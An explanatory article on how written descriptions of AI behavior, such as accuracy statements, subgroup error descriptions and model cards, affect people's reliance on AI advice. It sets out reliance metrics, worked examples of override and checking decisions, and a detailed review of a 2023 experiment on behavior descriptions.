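# Written descriptions of AI behavior and limitations, and their measured effect on user reliance

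## What counts as a written description of AI behavior, and how is its effect measured?

A written description of AI behavior is a text from which users can learn how well an AI system works and where it fails. It may be a single line under a chat window or a document of many pages. It often accompanies a decision aid, an AI system that gives a recommendation a person can either follow or override, meaning reject in favor of their own answer. For example, a loan officer may see a prediction that an applicant will default, or a student may ask a chatbot which option in a test question is correct. A description is useful to the extent that people who have read it follow the AI when it is right and override it when it is wrong.

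Research on this question grew out of older work on how people take advice from one another and how operators use automated machinery. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) reports that experiments with an AI as the adviser surged around 2020 and typically used systems that predict one label from a fixed set. Studies of chatbots came later and are still fewer.

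### The kinds of text

Suppose that an app called LeafCheck judges from a photograph whether a tomato leaf is diseased. Its developer could publish any of the following.

| Kind of text | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Accuracy statement | "LeafCheck is right about 88 of every 100 photographs." |
| Behavior description | "Under artificial light, LeafCheck misses 4 of every 10 diseased leaves." |
| Generic disclaimer | "LeafCheck can make mistakes." |
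| Model card | Two pages: intended for home gardens; tested on 5,000 photographs of six tomato varieties, with results for each; never tested on seedlings. |

An accuracy statement gives one success rate for all cases together, called the stated accuracy. The observed accuracy is the success rate that users see while working. The two can differ because the developer's test photographs were easier than the user's, or because a user who has seen only ten results has had good or bad luck.

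The term "behavior description" comes from *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023), which defines it as details of how an AI performs on a subgroup of cases that share a feature a person can recognize, such as dark images or short reviews. The paper's examples include a spam filter that wrongly flags marketing emails 53% of the time and a captioning system that often describes mountain climbing as skiing. The captioning example gives no percentage, but it may be more useful because a reader learns both when to doubt the caption and what to replace it with.

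A generic disclaimer has no such content. It is a global limitation statement, which is a statement about an AI's errors that applies equally to every case, and it gives no figures. "LeafCheck can make mistakes" is equally true of a photograph taken at noon and one taken under a lamp, so it gives the gardener no reason to treat them differently. An accuracy statement does not distinguish between the two photographs either, but it lets gardeners compare the app's accuracy with their own.

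Machine-learning researchers introduced the model card in 2019. It is a short structured document that reports a model's intended use, evaluation results and limitations, and it can contain accuracy statements and behavior descriptions. Users have to find the card themselves, but a developer can place a behavior description beside the photograph it concerns. For large AI systems, developers also publish system cards, which are long reports on testing and risks.

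Explanations and confidence scores appear in the same experiments and are easy to confuse with behavior descriptions. Cabrera and colleagues distinguish explanations, which cover why a system produced an output, from behavior descriptions, which cover what pattern its outputs follow. An explanation from LeafCheck, for example, might outline the brown rings that led it to report disease. A confidence score is a number that the system computes for each case, such as "72% sure", whereas people write a description in advance, from tests, and the same description serves for every member of the subgroup. This difference matters when a system assigns high confidence to a wrong output. LeafCheck could report 95% confidence on lamp-lit photographs that it misreads, and a user would learn of the problem only from someone who had tested the app on such photographs. Developers have to do that testing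 because, as Cabrera and colleagues point out, a model learned from data does not directly embody its makers' intentions, so they must find out what it has learned. Cabrera and colleagues see all three aids as compatible, so a user can have them at the same time.

### Reliance, trust and the mental model

Reliance means acting on the AI's recommendation. It is a behavior, so experimenters can observe it directly, as Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) emphasize in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*. Trust is an attitude, roughly the expectation that the AI will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they could lose something. Schemmer and colleagues give the example of a bank client, who may distrust an adviser but still decide that following the advice is the best option available, or may trust the adviser in general but reject a particular suggestion. Trust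 is thus neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance, as Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) also argue in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, because time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence affect the decision too.

Over-reliance means following the AI when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. Appropriate reliance means following the AI when its advice is better than one's own answer and overriding it otherwise.

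Researchers use these words somewhat differently. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found three competing schemes. The schemes differ, for example, on how to classify a gardener who thinks a diseased leaf is healthy, sees that LeafCheck agrees, and keeps that answer. Ten of the studies follow a traditional scheme that counts this as over-reliance, because the final answer matches wrong advice. Ten follow Schemmer and colleagues, who leave the case out because the gardener would have been wrong without the app. The other two use a scheme concerned with how technology influences its users, and classify the case as "detrimental reliance". Over-reliance rates from different studies therefore can't be compared without checking which cases each study counted.

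The first thing a description can change is the user's mental model, their picture of when the AI succeeds and when it fails. Several steps must then go right before a decision improves. The gardener must remember the sentence about artificial light, notice that the photograph was taken under a lamp, decide to disregard the app's answer, and be able to judge the leaf better than the app did. If any of these steps fails, even an accurate and well-written description may have no effect on decisions.

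### The two-stage experiment

Researchers usually test such a text with a two-stage experiment, which psychologists call the judge-advisor system. Participants first answer a case alone, then see the AI's advice and answer the same case again. The experimenter randomly assigns participants to groups, shows the description to one group but not another, and compares what the two groups do at the second stage. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used a design of this kind.

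Studies record a first answer, before participants see the advice, to separate influence from coincidence. If a participant calls a leaf diseased and the app does too, a final answer of "diseased" doesn't show whether the participant deferred to the app or ignored it. The first answer, the advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which gives eight combinations. In four of them, at least for questions with two possible answers, the advice matches the first answer, and Schemmer and colleagues exclude these. Excluding them loses little. In a pre-study with ten students for *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* (2024), no participant changed an answer when the advice matched it, so the main experiment showed advice only where it differed from the first answer. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, give another reason to record the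 first answer. It is needed to calculate how well an ideal decision-maker would have done by combining the person's information with the AI's, and so how much the real participants left unused.

The two-stage design is unrealistic for many workplaces, where the recommendation is on the screen from the start and nobody commits to an answer first. For this reason, Schoeffer and colleagues prefer to study the concurrent arrangement, where the case and the advice appear together. They add that people who have already answered may cling to their first guess. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, defend the two-stage design, arguing that paid participants with no stake in the task would otherwise hardly engage with it, which can inflate over-reliance. They also concede that having to answer first may itself make people more careful. Clinging to a first guess and being more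 careful would both reduce reliance, so two-stage experiments probably understate how often people follow a chatbot that they consult before thinking about the question.

### From answers to numbers

The simplest measure is the switch rate, which some papers call the switch fraction:

switch rate = switches to the AI's answer / cases in which the first answer differed from the advice

A related figure, the agreement fraction, is the share of all final answers that match the advice. It includes the uninformative cases where the person already agreed with the advice. For that reason, *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023), which reports both figures, restricts its measures of appropriate reliance to cases where the person initially disagreed.

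When the answer is a quantity, people can move part of the way. Weight of advice records how far they move from a first estimate toward the advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Someone who first guesses that a jar holds 200 beans, sees advice of 300 and settles on 250 has a weight of advice of 50/100, or 0.5. A value of 0 means the guess did not change, and 1 means the person fully adopted the advice. Values fall below 0 when people move away from the advice and rise above 1 when they overshoot it. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) notes that the ratio becomes unstable when the advice is close to the first estimate. In an extreme case reported by Bo and colleagues, a participant who had guessed 600 saw advice of 544 and then answered 4,480, which gives a weight of −69.3. They dropped values above 5 or below −5.

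To count acts of reliance, a researcher must also choose a cut-off. In Bo and colleagues' bean-counting task, 79.7% of trials counted as reliance if any movement toward the advice was enough, but only 32.7% did if participants had to adopt the advice almost entirely.

Neither the switch rate nor the weight of advice depends on whether the advice was any good. For that, one has to sort the disagreements by the quality of the advice. Bo and colleagues, adapting the scheme of Schemmer and colleagues, use three figures:

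RLR = good advice followed / (good advice followed + good advice rejected)

RSR = bad advice rejected / (bad advice rejected + bad advice followed)

ARR = RLR / (1 − RSR)

Relative LLM reliance (RLR) is the rate at which people follow good advice from a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots. A low RLR indicates under-reliance. Papers on other AI systems call this measure relative AI reliance (RAIR). Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the rate at which people keep their own answer when given bad advice, so 1 − RSR is the rate of over-reliance. The appropriate reliance ratio (ARR) compares how often people follow good advice with how often they follow bad advice. An ARR of 1 means they follow both equally often and show no ability to tell them apart.

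"Good" here means better than the person's first answer. In an estimation task, advice can be wrong and still be good. If a jar holds 500 beans and the person first guessed 200, advice of 350 is an improvement. In a multiple-choice question, the person and the AI can give different wrong answers. Bo and colleagues count switching to the AI's answer in that case as over-reliance, because the new answer is also wrong.

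### A worked example

In a hypothetical study, three groups of gardeners use LeafCheck. One group reads no text about the app, one reads text A and one reads text B. Each group makes 40 decisions in which the gardener's first answer and the app's advice disagree, and the app is right in 20 of them. A leaf is either diseased or healthy, so exactly one of the two is correct in every disagreement.

| | No text | Text A | Text B |
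|---|---|---|---|
| Good advice followed | 14 | 7 | 14 |
| Good advice rejected | 6 | 13 | 6 |
| Bad advice followed | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Bad advice rejected | 8 | 14 | 14 |
| RLR | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| RSR | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| ARR | 1.17 | 1.17 | 2.33 |
| Correct final answers | 22 | 21 | 28 |

Without a text, the gardeners follow 14 of 20 pieces of good advice, so RLR is 0.70. They reject 8 of 20 pieces of bad advice, so RSR is 0.40 and over-reliance is 0.60. ARR is 0.70/0.60, or 1.17, which is only slightly better than following at random.

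Text A halves over-reliance, from 0.60 to 0.30, but the gardeners who read it also follow good advice half as often. Their ARR does not change, and they end with one correct answer fewer. They have become more reluctant to follow the app in general and no better at recognizing its mistakes. Text B reduces over-reliance by the same amount without reducing the use of good advice, and its readers get 28 answers right. An experimenter who measured only over-reliance could not tell the two texts apart. Bo and colleagues found a pattern like text A's when they tested a disclaimer and two other interventions on advice from the language model GPT-4o. Reductions in over-reliance mostly came without a significant gain in ARR.

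The even split between good and bad advice also makes text A look better than it should. Experimenters often choose an even split to have enough errors to study, but a decent decision aid in ordinary use may be right in most disagreements. If LeafCheck were right in 30 of the 40 and the gardeners followed good and bad advice at the same rates as before, those without a text would get 25 answers right and the readers of text A would get between 17 and 18.

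ARR should not be reported alone either. Suppose a fourth text frightened gardeners so much that they followed only 2 of the 20 pieces of good advice and 1 of the 20 pieces of bad advice. ARR would rise to 0.10/0.05, or 2.0, but gardeners would give only 21 correct answers, fewer than with no text. Readers can spot this when a study reports RLR and RSR separately.

Accuracy can also mislead in the opposite direction, by rising when people's judgment has not improved. Schoeffer and colleagues consider an AI that is right in 7 of 10 decisions with two options each. A person who always follows it gets 7 right without using any judgment, so a text that merely makes people more compliant can raise their accuracy. The rate of following is not a sufficient measure either, since a person who follows 7 of the 10 recommendations may get anywhere from 4 to 10 decisions right, depending on which 7 they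 follow. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a real example, an experiment in which adding explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the advice was wrong, participants overrode it in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance. The gain is therefore no evidence that participants had become better at telling correct advice from incorrect.

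### Why trust ratings are weaker evidence

Many studies also ask participants how much they trust the AI. A fall in that rating after people read a warning is weaker evidence than a fall in over-reliance, because the rating is only loosely related to what people do. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' self-reported reliance correlated with their tendency to follow the AI's recommendation at r = 0.425, so it accounted for about 18% of the variation in behavior (R² = 0.181). Even a perfect correlation would show only how much people follow the AI, which reveals little about the quality of their decisions, as the example of the gardeners who read text A shows. Trust ratings could fall after people read either text A or text B, or without any change in behavior.

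The evidence from behavioral measures also has limits. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of their 22 studies used lay participants and that 7 used simulated AI systems. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that the underlying model of one case, one recommendation and one decision fits conversation poorly. This matters more as chatbots replace single-label classifiers. A user may take the structure of a chatbot's answer and discard its facts, or adopt a way of framing the problem three turns before any decision. They propose also recording, for example, how much of the AI's text remains in the user's final draft and whether users click on sources. Clicks can indicate verification, which means checking an AI's answer against another source before acting on it. A count of switches does not distinguish a user who checks a wrong answer against a poor source before accepting it from one who accepts it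 without reading it.

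## When is it worth overriding an AI?

The best score a description could produce is that of a user who remembered it perfectly and acted on it every time, which no real user does. In an invented example, a museum volunteer is cataloguing 100 images of birds with an app that names the species. The app is right on 95% of the 80 ordinary images and 40% of the 20 dim ones. Working alone, the volunteer is right on 70% of each kind.

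A volunteer who always follows the app gets 84 images right, 76 ordinary and 8 dim. Suppose the museum adds a behavior description: "On dim images, this app names the wrong bird 6 times in 10." A volunteer who follows the app on ordinary images and overrides it on dim ones gets 90 right, 76 ordinary and 14 dim.

A general warning applies equally to every image, so if it has any effect, it might lead the volunteer to override a random fifth of them. At 84% accuracy, the app would get 67.2 of the other 80 images right, and at 70%, the volunteer would get 14 of the 20 overridden images right. The total of 81.2 is almost three fewer than the app would get alone, whereas the description adds six correct answers with the same number of overrides.

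### The override rule

Wherever users override, their own chance of being right replaces the AI's. Overriding a share d of cases, regardless of which cases they are, therefore has this effect:

change in accuracy = d × (user's accuracy − AI's accuracy)

For the general warning, this is 0.2 × (70 − 84), or −2.8 percentage points. The same rule works for a subgroup if both accuracies are measured on that subgroup. For the dim images, it gives 0.2 × (70 − 40), or +6 points.

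General caution costs more as the AI improves. For a user who is right 70% of the time and overrides a random fifth of cases, the effect is:

| AI's accuracy | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| 60% | +2 points |
| 70% | 0 |
| 84% | −2.8 points |
| 95% | −5 points |

A warning that helped users of a weak system can harm them after an upgrade, even if its wording and their reaction stay the same.

*Beyond AI advice* (2026) gives a more general formula, based on how often people follow correct advice and how often they follow incorrect advice (RLR and 1 − RSR in the previous section). When the two rates are equal, the formula reduces to the override rule. If the volunteer's errors are independent of the app's, only the app is right on an average of 25.2 images, and only the volunteer is right on 11.2. By the formula, the volunteer must then reject incorrect advice at more than 2.25 times the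 rate they reject correct advice (25.2 ÷ 11.2) to beat the app alone.

Blind overriding reduces accuracy even more when there are only two possible answers, because overriding then means choosing the other one. Schoeffer and colleagues give the example of an AI that is right 70% of the time. They calculate that a user who follows 70% of its advice at random can expect an accuracy of 0.7 × 70 + 0.3 × 30, or 58%. Expected accuracy falls linearly as such a user overrides more, and it never exceeds the AI's own accuracy.

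A description also doesn't help a user who is no better than the AI on the subgroup. If the volunteer is right on only 40% of dim images, overriding the AI on them leaves the total at 84. At 30%, the total falls to 82. Dim images are hard for people too, so this could easily happen. Evidence from bail decisions suggests that many people who override an algorithm should not. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang) found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most chose their overrides no better than at random. The other 10% outperformed the algorithm in accuracy and fairness.

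Information can't hurt an ideal user, who is free to ignore it. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) uses this fact to split the benefit of AI advice into the value of what it adds to the person's own knowledge, minus a penalty for using it badly. The same split is useful for descriptions. A volunteer who had already noticed the app's trouble with dim images would gain nothing from reading about it. One who is right on 30% of dim images and overrides the app on them anyway incurs the penalty. The benefit also depends on how many images are dim. If only 2 of the 100 were, perfect use of the description would add 0.6 of a correct answer.

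### Checking instead of overriding

Often the user can also verify the answer, for example by looking the bird up in a field guide. Suppose that a check takes 6 minutes and always reveals the right name, and that correcting a wrong name in the catalogue later takes 60 minutes. On average, a check saves 60 minutes multiplied by the chance that the app is wrong, so it is worth doing when the error rate is above 6/60, or 10%. The error rate is 5% on ordinary images and 60% on dim ones, so only the dim ones are worth checking.

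| What the volunteer checks | Minutes spent checking | Minutes lost to missed errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 960 | 960 |
| A random fifth | 120 | 768 | 888 |
| Everything | 600 | 0 | 600 |
| Only dim images | 120 | 240 | 360 |

Here a general warning does help. The app is wrong on 16% of all images, which is above the 10% threshold, so even a randomly chosen check saves time on average. The description saves even more time, 240 minutes compared with checking everything, which is the best uniform policy. It also helps a volunteer who is right on only 40% of dim images and so could not have gained from overriding.

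Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, derive a general version of the threshold. In their model a correct decision earns 1 and a mistake costs β. Users can accept the AI's answer, which is right with probability p, or solve the task themselves at a cost λ, in which case they are right with probability a. Accepting has an expected payoff of p − (1 − p)β, and solving has one of a − (1 − a)β − λ. Accepting is at least as good when

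p ≥ a − λ/(1 + β)

In the museum example, a is 1 because the field guide always gives the right name, λ is 6, and 1 + β, the difference in value between a right and a wrong entry, is 60. The volunteer should accept the app's answer when it is at least 90% likely to be right, which matches the earlier threshold of a 10% error rate. If looking the bird up gave the right name only 85% of the time, a would be 0.85 and checking would be worthwhile only above an error rate of 25%.

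Some evidence suggests that people weigh effort against benefit in roughly this way. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, ran five studies in which 731 participants looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Explanations made no difference to over-reliance on easy mazes but reduced it on harder ones, where checking an explanation took much less effort than solving the maze. Over-reliance also fell when the explanations were easier to understand and when correct answers paid more. The studies varied explanations, so they don't show that a written description of the AI would have the same effect, but they suggest that a description will change reliance little if checking remains laborious.

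### When the assumptions fail

The figure of 360 minutes depends on a perfect check, equally costly errors and a volunteer who always recognizes a dim image.

In *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026), more effort raises the chance of catching an error, with diminishing returns, and a worker who catches one must still redo the task and may fail. Suppose that the volunteer's 6-minute check catches 80% of errors, that redoing the identification takes 10 minutes, and that the new answer is right 90% of the time. Catching an error then saves an average of 0.9 × 60 − 10 = 44 minutes, so a check saves an average of 0.8 × 44 = 35.2 minutes when the app is wrong. The error rate above which checking is worthwhile rises from 10% to 6 / 35.2, or about 17%. The dim images are still well above this threshold, but a subgroup with a 15% error rate would no longer be worth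 checking.

Huang and colleagues also prove that small differences in checking ability can change the best strategy from careful checking to no checking. Two workers with nearly equal skills could therefore read the same description and rationally make opposite choices about checking. This result is purely theoretical.

**Unequal consequences.** Whether an AI's answer is worth checking depends on the error rate multiplied by the harm each error does, and a description usually gives only the error rate. If a wrong name on a dim image took 8 minutes to fix, a 6-minute check would save only 4.8 minutes on average and would not be worthwhile. If a wrong name on an ordinary image took 200 minutes to fix, the same check would save 10 minutes on average and would be worthwhile despite the 5% error rate. The decision also depends on whose time is lost. A volunteer who personally loses only 8 of the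 60 minutes would gain from checking only if the error rate were above 75%, so they have no selfish reason to check even dim images, however well they understand the description. Huang and colleagues build their model around this conflict between worker and institution.

Rejecting a correct answer can also do harm. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) assigns that mistake its own penalty and proves that the best policy then has two thresholds. If leaving out a correct name is as bad as losing 30 minutes, the volunteer should reject the app's answer unchecked when it is less than 20% likely to be right, accept it unchecked when it is more than 90% likely, and check it in between. The volunteer should still check answers for dim images, which are 40% likely to be right.

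**Unrecognized subgroups.** Suppose that the volunteer notices only a share h of the dim images and mistakes a share f of the ordinary ones for dim. Overriding gains 0.30 of a correct answer on each dim image and loses 0.25 on each ordinary one, so the total is

84 + 6h − 20f

Mistakes about ordinary images have a large effect because there are four times as many of them. With h = 0.75 and f = 0.25, the total is 83.5, slightly worse than always following the app. These mistakes do less harm when the volunteer is choosing which images to check. The same volunteer would check 15 dim and 20 ordinary images and miss six errors, for a total of 570 minutes, which is still better than checking everything. A description of a subgroup that people recognize unreliably may therefore help them decide what to check even if it is a poor guide to when to override.

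### Relying too much and relying on the wrong cases

The calculations so far start from known accuracies, but an experimenter sees only what participants did and has to work out what went wrong. Guo and colleagues separate two possible failures. People may follow the AI too often or too rarely overall, or they may follow it at about the right rate but in the wrong cases.

Their method compares the participants' score with three others. The baseline is the better of always following the AI and never following it, which is 84 in the museum. The benchmark is the score of an ideal decision-maker with the same information, which is 90 if the only useful information is whether an image is dim. The constrained score falls between these two. It is the score of an ideal decision-maker who must follow the AI as often as the participants did but can choose in which cases. The reliance loss is the benchmark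 minus the constrained score, and the discrimination loss is the constrained score minus the participants' actual score.

As with the switch rate, only disagreements count. If their errors are independent, the volunteer and the app disagree, with one of them right, on 25.6 ordinary and 10.8 dim images. The ideal user follows the app on the ordinary images, which make up 70% of these disagreements. Both losses below are measured in images. Guo and colleagues divide them by the gap between baseline and benchmark, which is 6 here, to compare different tasks.

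| Volunteer's behavior | Share of disagreements followed | Correct | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows | 100% | 84 | 6 | 0 |
| Overrides a random fifth | 80% | 81.2 | 2.0 | 6.8 |
| Overrides 30% at random | 70% | 79.8 | 0 | 10.2 |
| Overrides on dim images | 70% | 90 | 0 | 0 |

The volunteer who always follows the app relies on it too much. With general caution, the volunteer follows it closer to the ideal 70% of the time but gets worse results, because the loss from choosing the wrong cases to override grows faster than the reliance loss shrinks.

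Guo and colleagues found a similar imbalance when they reanalyzed an earlier experiment with questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The AI was about as accurate as the participants, who followed it more often than the ideal user would have. The original researchers suspected that explanations had not helped because participants relied on the AI too much. In the reanalysis, however, following the AI too often accounted for very little of participants' lost performance, and most of the loss came from poor choices about which questions to follow it on. Guo and colleagues conclude that designers should help users tell likely successes from likely failures, as behavior descriptions are meant to do, instead of adjusting users' overall trust.

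When every case is unique, a benchmark based on an ideal decision-maker can exaggerate how much participants could have gained, because it is fitted to coincidences in the experimental data. Guo and colleagues repeated their analysis with a more cautious estimate and reached the same conclusions. Some tasks leave little to gain, as in a study of fake hotel reviews where the AI was consistently better than the participants.

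Reducing one kind of loss does not necessarily reduce the other. In an experiment on predicting whether defendants would be re-arrested, participants who answered before seeing the AI's advice had a lower reliance loss than those who saw it immediately, but a slightly higher discrimination loss. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) uses signal detection theory to draw a related distinction between how well people can tell cases apart and how much evidence they require before acting. Participants in its experiment were about equally accurate with different AI designs, but those who received direct recommendations required less evidence.

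Guo and colleagues note that discrimination loss can occur because people misjudge either how likely the AI is to be right or how likely they are to be right themselves. A description of the AI addresses only the first misjudgment. The volunteer who is right on 30% of dim images but believes the figure is 70% will still lose two correct answers after reading an accurate description and applying it correctly.

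## Does naming the cases where an AI fails help people override it?

The museum volunteer gained six correct answers from one sentence about dim images only because the calculation assumed a reader who always acts on that sentence. In a 2023 paper, Cabrera and colleagues tested how real people use such descriptions, recruiting 225 people for three tasks. The descriptions clearly helped participants override the AI on only one kind of case, a pair of similar woodpeckers.

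### The experiment

The participants were US workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each labeled 30 cases in one of three tasks, under one of three conditions, with 25 people in each combination of task and condition. Some worked without an AI. Others read that an AI was 90% accurate, then saw its answer to each case. The rest saw the same AI and accuracy statement, plus descriptions of the AI's behavior.

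The AI was a mock-up with error rates the researchers set in advance. It was right on 19 of 20 ordinary cases but wrong far more often on two subgroups of five cases each.

| Task | Possible answers | AI right on 2 of 5 (40%) | AI right on 1 of 5 (20%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this hotel review genuine or fake? | 2 | Reviews under 50 words | Reviews with more than 3 exclamation marks |
| What does this satellite image show? | 10 | Clouds and glaciers | Meadows and golf courses |
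| Which species is this bird? | 10 | Cactus wrens and house wrens | Red-bellied and red-headed woodpeckers |

The researchers chose subgroups that cause trouble for real models. They took the review features from research on language model failures and the landscapes from the error records of published image classifiers, and they paired birds of the same family. Cabrera and colleagues say that users may have to work with a known weakness for some time, because new training data is expensive and repairing one failure often causes another.

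Each description was a single sentence. In the review task it read something like "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance", and in the image tasks something like "the model confuses these two classes 80% of the time". Descriptions appeared only for the ten cases in the weak subgroups, each on the same screen as its case.

Because of this placement, participants did not have to remember the description or recognize that it applied, as users must when they read a sentence once in a manual. They only had to decide whether to override the AI and then find a better answer. They could also infer from the absence of a description on the other 20 cases that the AI had no known weakness there, which a sentence in a manual would not let them do.

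### Overall accuracy

Accuracy rose significantly in two of the three tasks, but only compared with people who had no AI. The differences below are the midpoints of the published 95% confidence intervals, which follow in parentheses.

| Task | AI with descriptions, compared with no AI | AI with descriptions, compared with AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews | +14 points (6 to 22) | Not significant |
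| Satellite images | Not significant | Not significant |
| Birds | +8 points (0 to 16) | Not significant |

Only the comparison with AI alone isolates the effect of the descriptions, because people who have an AI and descriptions differ in two ways from people who have neither. There was no significant difference between the two AI conditions in any task. In the review task, the AI with descriptions raised accuracy significantly compared with no AI, while the AI alone did not. This doesn't show that the descriptions helped, because two nearly identical results can fall on opposite sides of the significance threshold.

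The descriptions may still have had an effect. Judging by the width of the intervals, the difference between two conditions had to reach about 8 points, or 2.4 of the 30 cases, to be statistically significant, so the experiment could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

### Where the descriptions helped

On woodpeckers, participants with the AI alone did significantly worse than participants without an AI. People could tell the two species apart unaided, but many accepted the AI's wrong answers. Participants who also read the description did significantly better than those with the AI alone. The description therefore reduced over-reliance and roughly undid the AI's harm, but there is no evidence that it made people better at recognizing woodpeckers than they were unaided.

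This is the only subgroup in the three tasks where descriptions made a significant difference compared with the AI alone. The difference across the three conditions for woodpeckers (p = 0.002) remained significant after multiplying the p-value by nine to correct for the number of subgroups tested (p = 0.018).

The woodpeckers met two requirements that Cabrera and colleagues consider necessary: participants with the AI alone often missed its mistakes, and participants who were warned could correct them. The wording may also have helped, since naming two species that the AI confuses narrows the choice from ten species to two. Participants received the same kind of sentence about wrens, but the results for wrens did not differ significantly between conditions. The AI was right twice as often about wrens as about woodpeckers, which left less to gain from overriding it.

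Satellite images did not meet the first requirement. People working alone were right about 90% of the time, and Cabrera and colleagues believe that participants caught the AI's errors without a prompt. There was also little room for improvement. If participants were 90% accurate on every kind of image, they would get 27 of 30 right alone. If they followed the AI on the 20 ordinary images and ignored it on the other ten, they would get 19 + 9, or 28, right. The experiment could not detect a gain of one image because it needed a difference of a couple.

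In the review task, nearly all of the improvement came from reviews without a description. Participants with descriptions got about 4.2 more of the 30 reviews right than participants without an AI, a difference of 14 percentage points. On the 20 reviews without a description, the difference was about 20.5 percentage points, or 4.1 reviews. The ten reviews with a description therefore added only about 0.1 correct answers, and the researchers found no significant differences between conditions on those ten.

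Cabrera and colleagues did not expect this result. They suggest that descriptions confine the AI's errors to predictable subgroups, so the AI seems more reliable everywhere else and people follow it more. This is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. On ordinary reviews, participants who had the AI but no descriptions were already about 13.5 points more accurate than those without an AI. Descriptions added about 7 points, and an interval as wide as the published ones would run from −3.5 to 17.5. On ordinary satellite images, they added about 1 point. For birds, the researchers report that participants in both AI conditions did significantly better than those without an AI, but that the two conditions did not differ significantly from each other.

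Earlier experiments had found that explaining a system's errors can raise trust, but participants here gave similar ratings with and without descriptions when asked how much they trusted the AI, how helpful it was and how likely they were to use it again. Most ratings were favorable. On woodpeckers, behavior changed without a detectable change in attitude, which is another reason to treat trust ratings as weak evidence about reliance.

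### Why participants scored below the AI on reviews

A participant who always followed the AI would have got 22 of the 30 reviews right. Participants could also reverse the AI's answer, because a review is either genuine or fake. Reversing turns 2 correct answers out of 5 into 3, and 1 out of 5 into 4. The table compares these strategies with two that use a participant's own judgment, which is assumed to be 56% accurate, as it was for people without an AI.

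| Strategy | Ordinary reviews (20) | Short reviews (5) | Reviews with exclamation marks (5) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use own judgment throughout | 11.2 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 16.8 |
| Always follow the AI | 19 | 2 | 1 | 22 |
| Follow the AI, but use own judgment where a description appears | 19 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 24.6 |
| Follow the AI, but reverse it where a description appears | 19 | 3 | 4 | 26 |

Someone who knows nothing about fake reviews and uses only the AI and the descriptions could therefore get at most 26 of 30 right, or 87%. People without an AI were 56% accurate, and participants with the AI and descriptions were about 14 points more accurate. That puts them at about 70%, or 21 of 30, which is slightly worse than if they had never overridden the AI.

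Cabrera and colleagues think that the descriptions were not "actionable" enough, so participants who knew that the AI was probably wrong still did not know whether to override it. Actionability is one of their three principles for writing descriptions, along with simplicity and significance, and it requires a description to suggest both whether and how to override the AI. In a task with two possible answers, "20% accurate" does imply both, since the opposite answer must be right 80% of the time, but participants had to work this out for themselves. Someone who read the figure as a reason to ignore the AI would have relied on their own judgment, which was little better than chance. A sentence such as "For reviews like this one, the opposite of the AI's answer is usually right" would have made the inference unnecessary. The researchers list suggested alternative answers among the variations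 that future experiments could test.

This explains only part of the shortfall, however. If participants had reversed the AI's answers on the ten reviews with descriptions instead of using their own judgment, they would have gotten only 1.4 more right, almost all on reviews with exclamation marks. They probably lost more by overriding good advice on the 20 ordinary reviews, which had no descriptions. If people without an AI were 56% accurate on those too, participants with descriptions got about 15.3 of them right (76.5%), nearly four fewer than the 19 they would have gotten by following the AI.

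Telling participants their own accuracy would remedy that loss. They did not have that figure, so they may not have realized how rarely they should override the AI on ordinary reviews.

Practice may have reduced the losses. Among participants with descriptions, accuracy on reviews rose an average of 0.62 percentage points per case (p = 0.020), or about 18 points from the first review to the last. If their accuracy rose steadily and averaged 70%, they passed the AI's 73% after about 21 reviews. In the bird task, accuracy rose half as fast (p = 0.035). Cabrera and colleagues present these trends as exploratory, and a significant trend in one condition does not prove that people in the other conditions learned more slowly. Still, descriptions may help someone who uses the same AI every day more than a 15-minute session can show.

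Regular users may also notice where an AI fails without being told. One participant in the bird task who saw no descriptions wrote that the AI usually identified the general type of bird but could get the subtype wrong. The AI's errors in both subgroups were of this kind, and the participant's account was more general than either description.

### How much weight the study can bear

Each combination of task and condition had only about 23 people. The researchers excluded 13 people who failed an attention check and three whose accuracy was below 10%, which should leave 209. The published tests imply 205, with 67 in the review task, 70 in the satellite task and 68 in the bird task. Each person also saw only five cases from each weak subgroup, so a single answer changed that person's accuracy on the subgroup by 20 percentage points.

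Participants read that the AI was 90% accurate, but it was right on only 73.3% of the cases they saw. Cabrera and colleagues explain that including two very weak subgroups while keeping the AI's accuracy at 90% would have made the session too long. To reach 90% with ten weak cases, each participant would have needed 120 ordinary ones. Weak cases would then have made up about 1 in 13 cases instead of 1 in 3, so a description that helped equally on each weak case would have had less than a quarter of the effect on overall accuracy.

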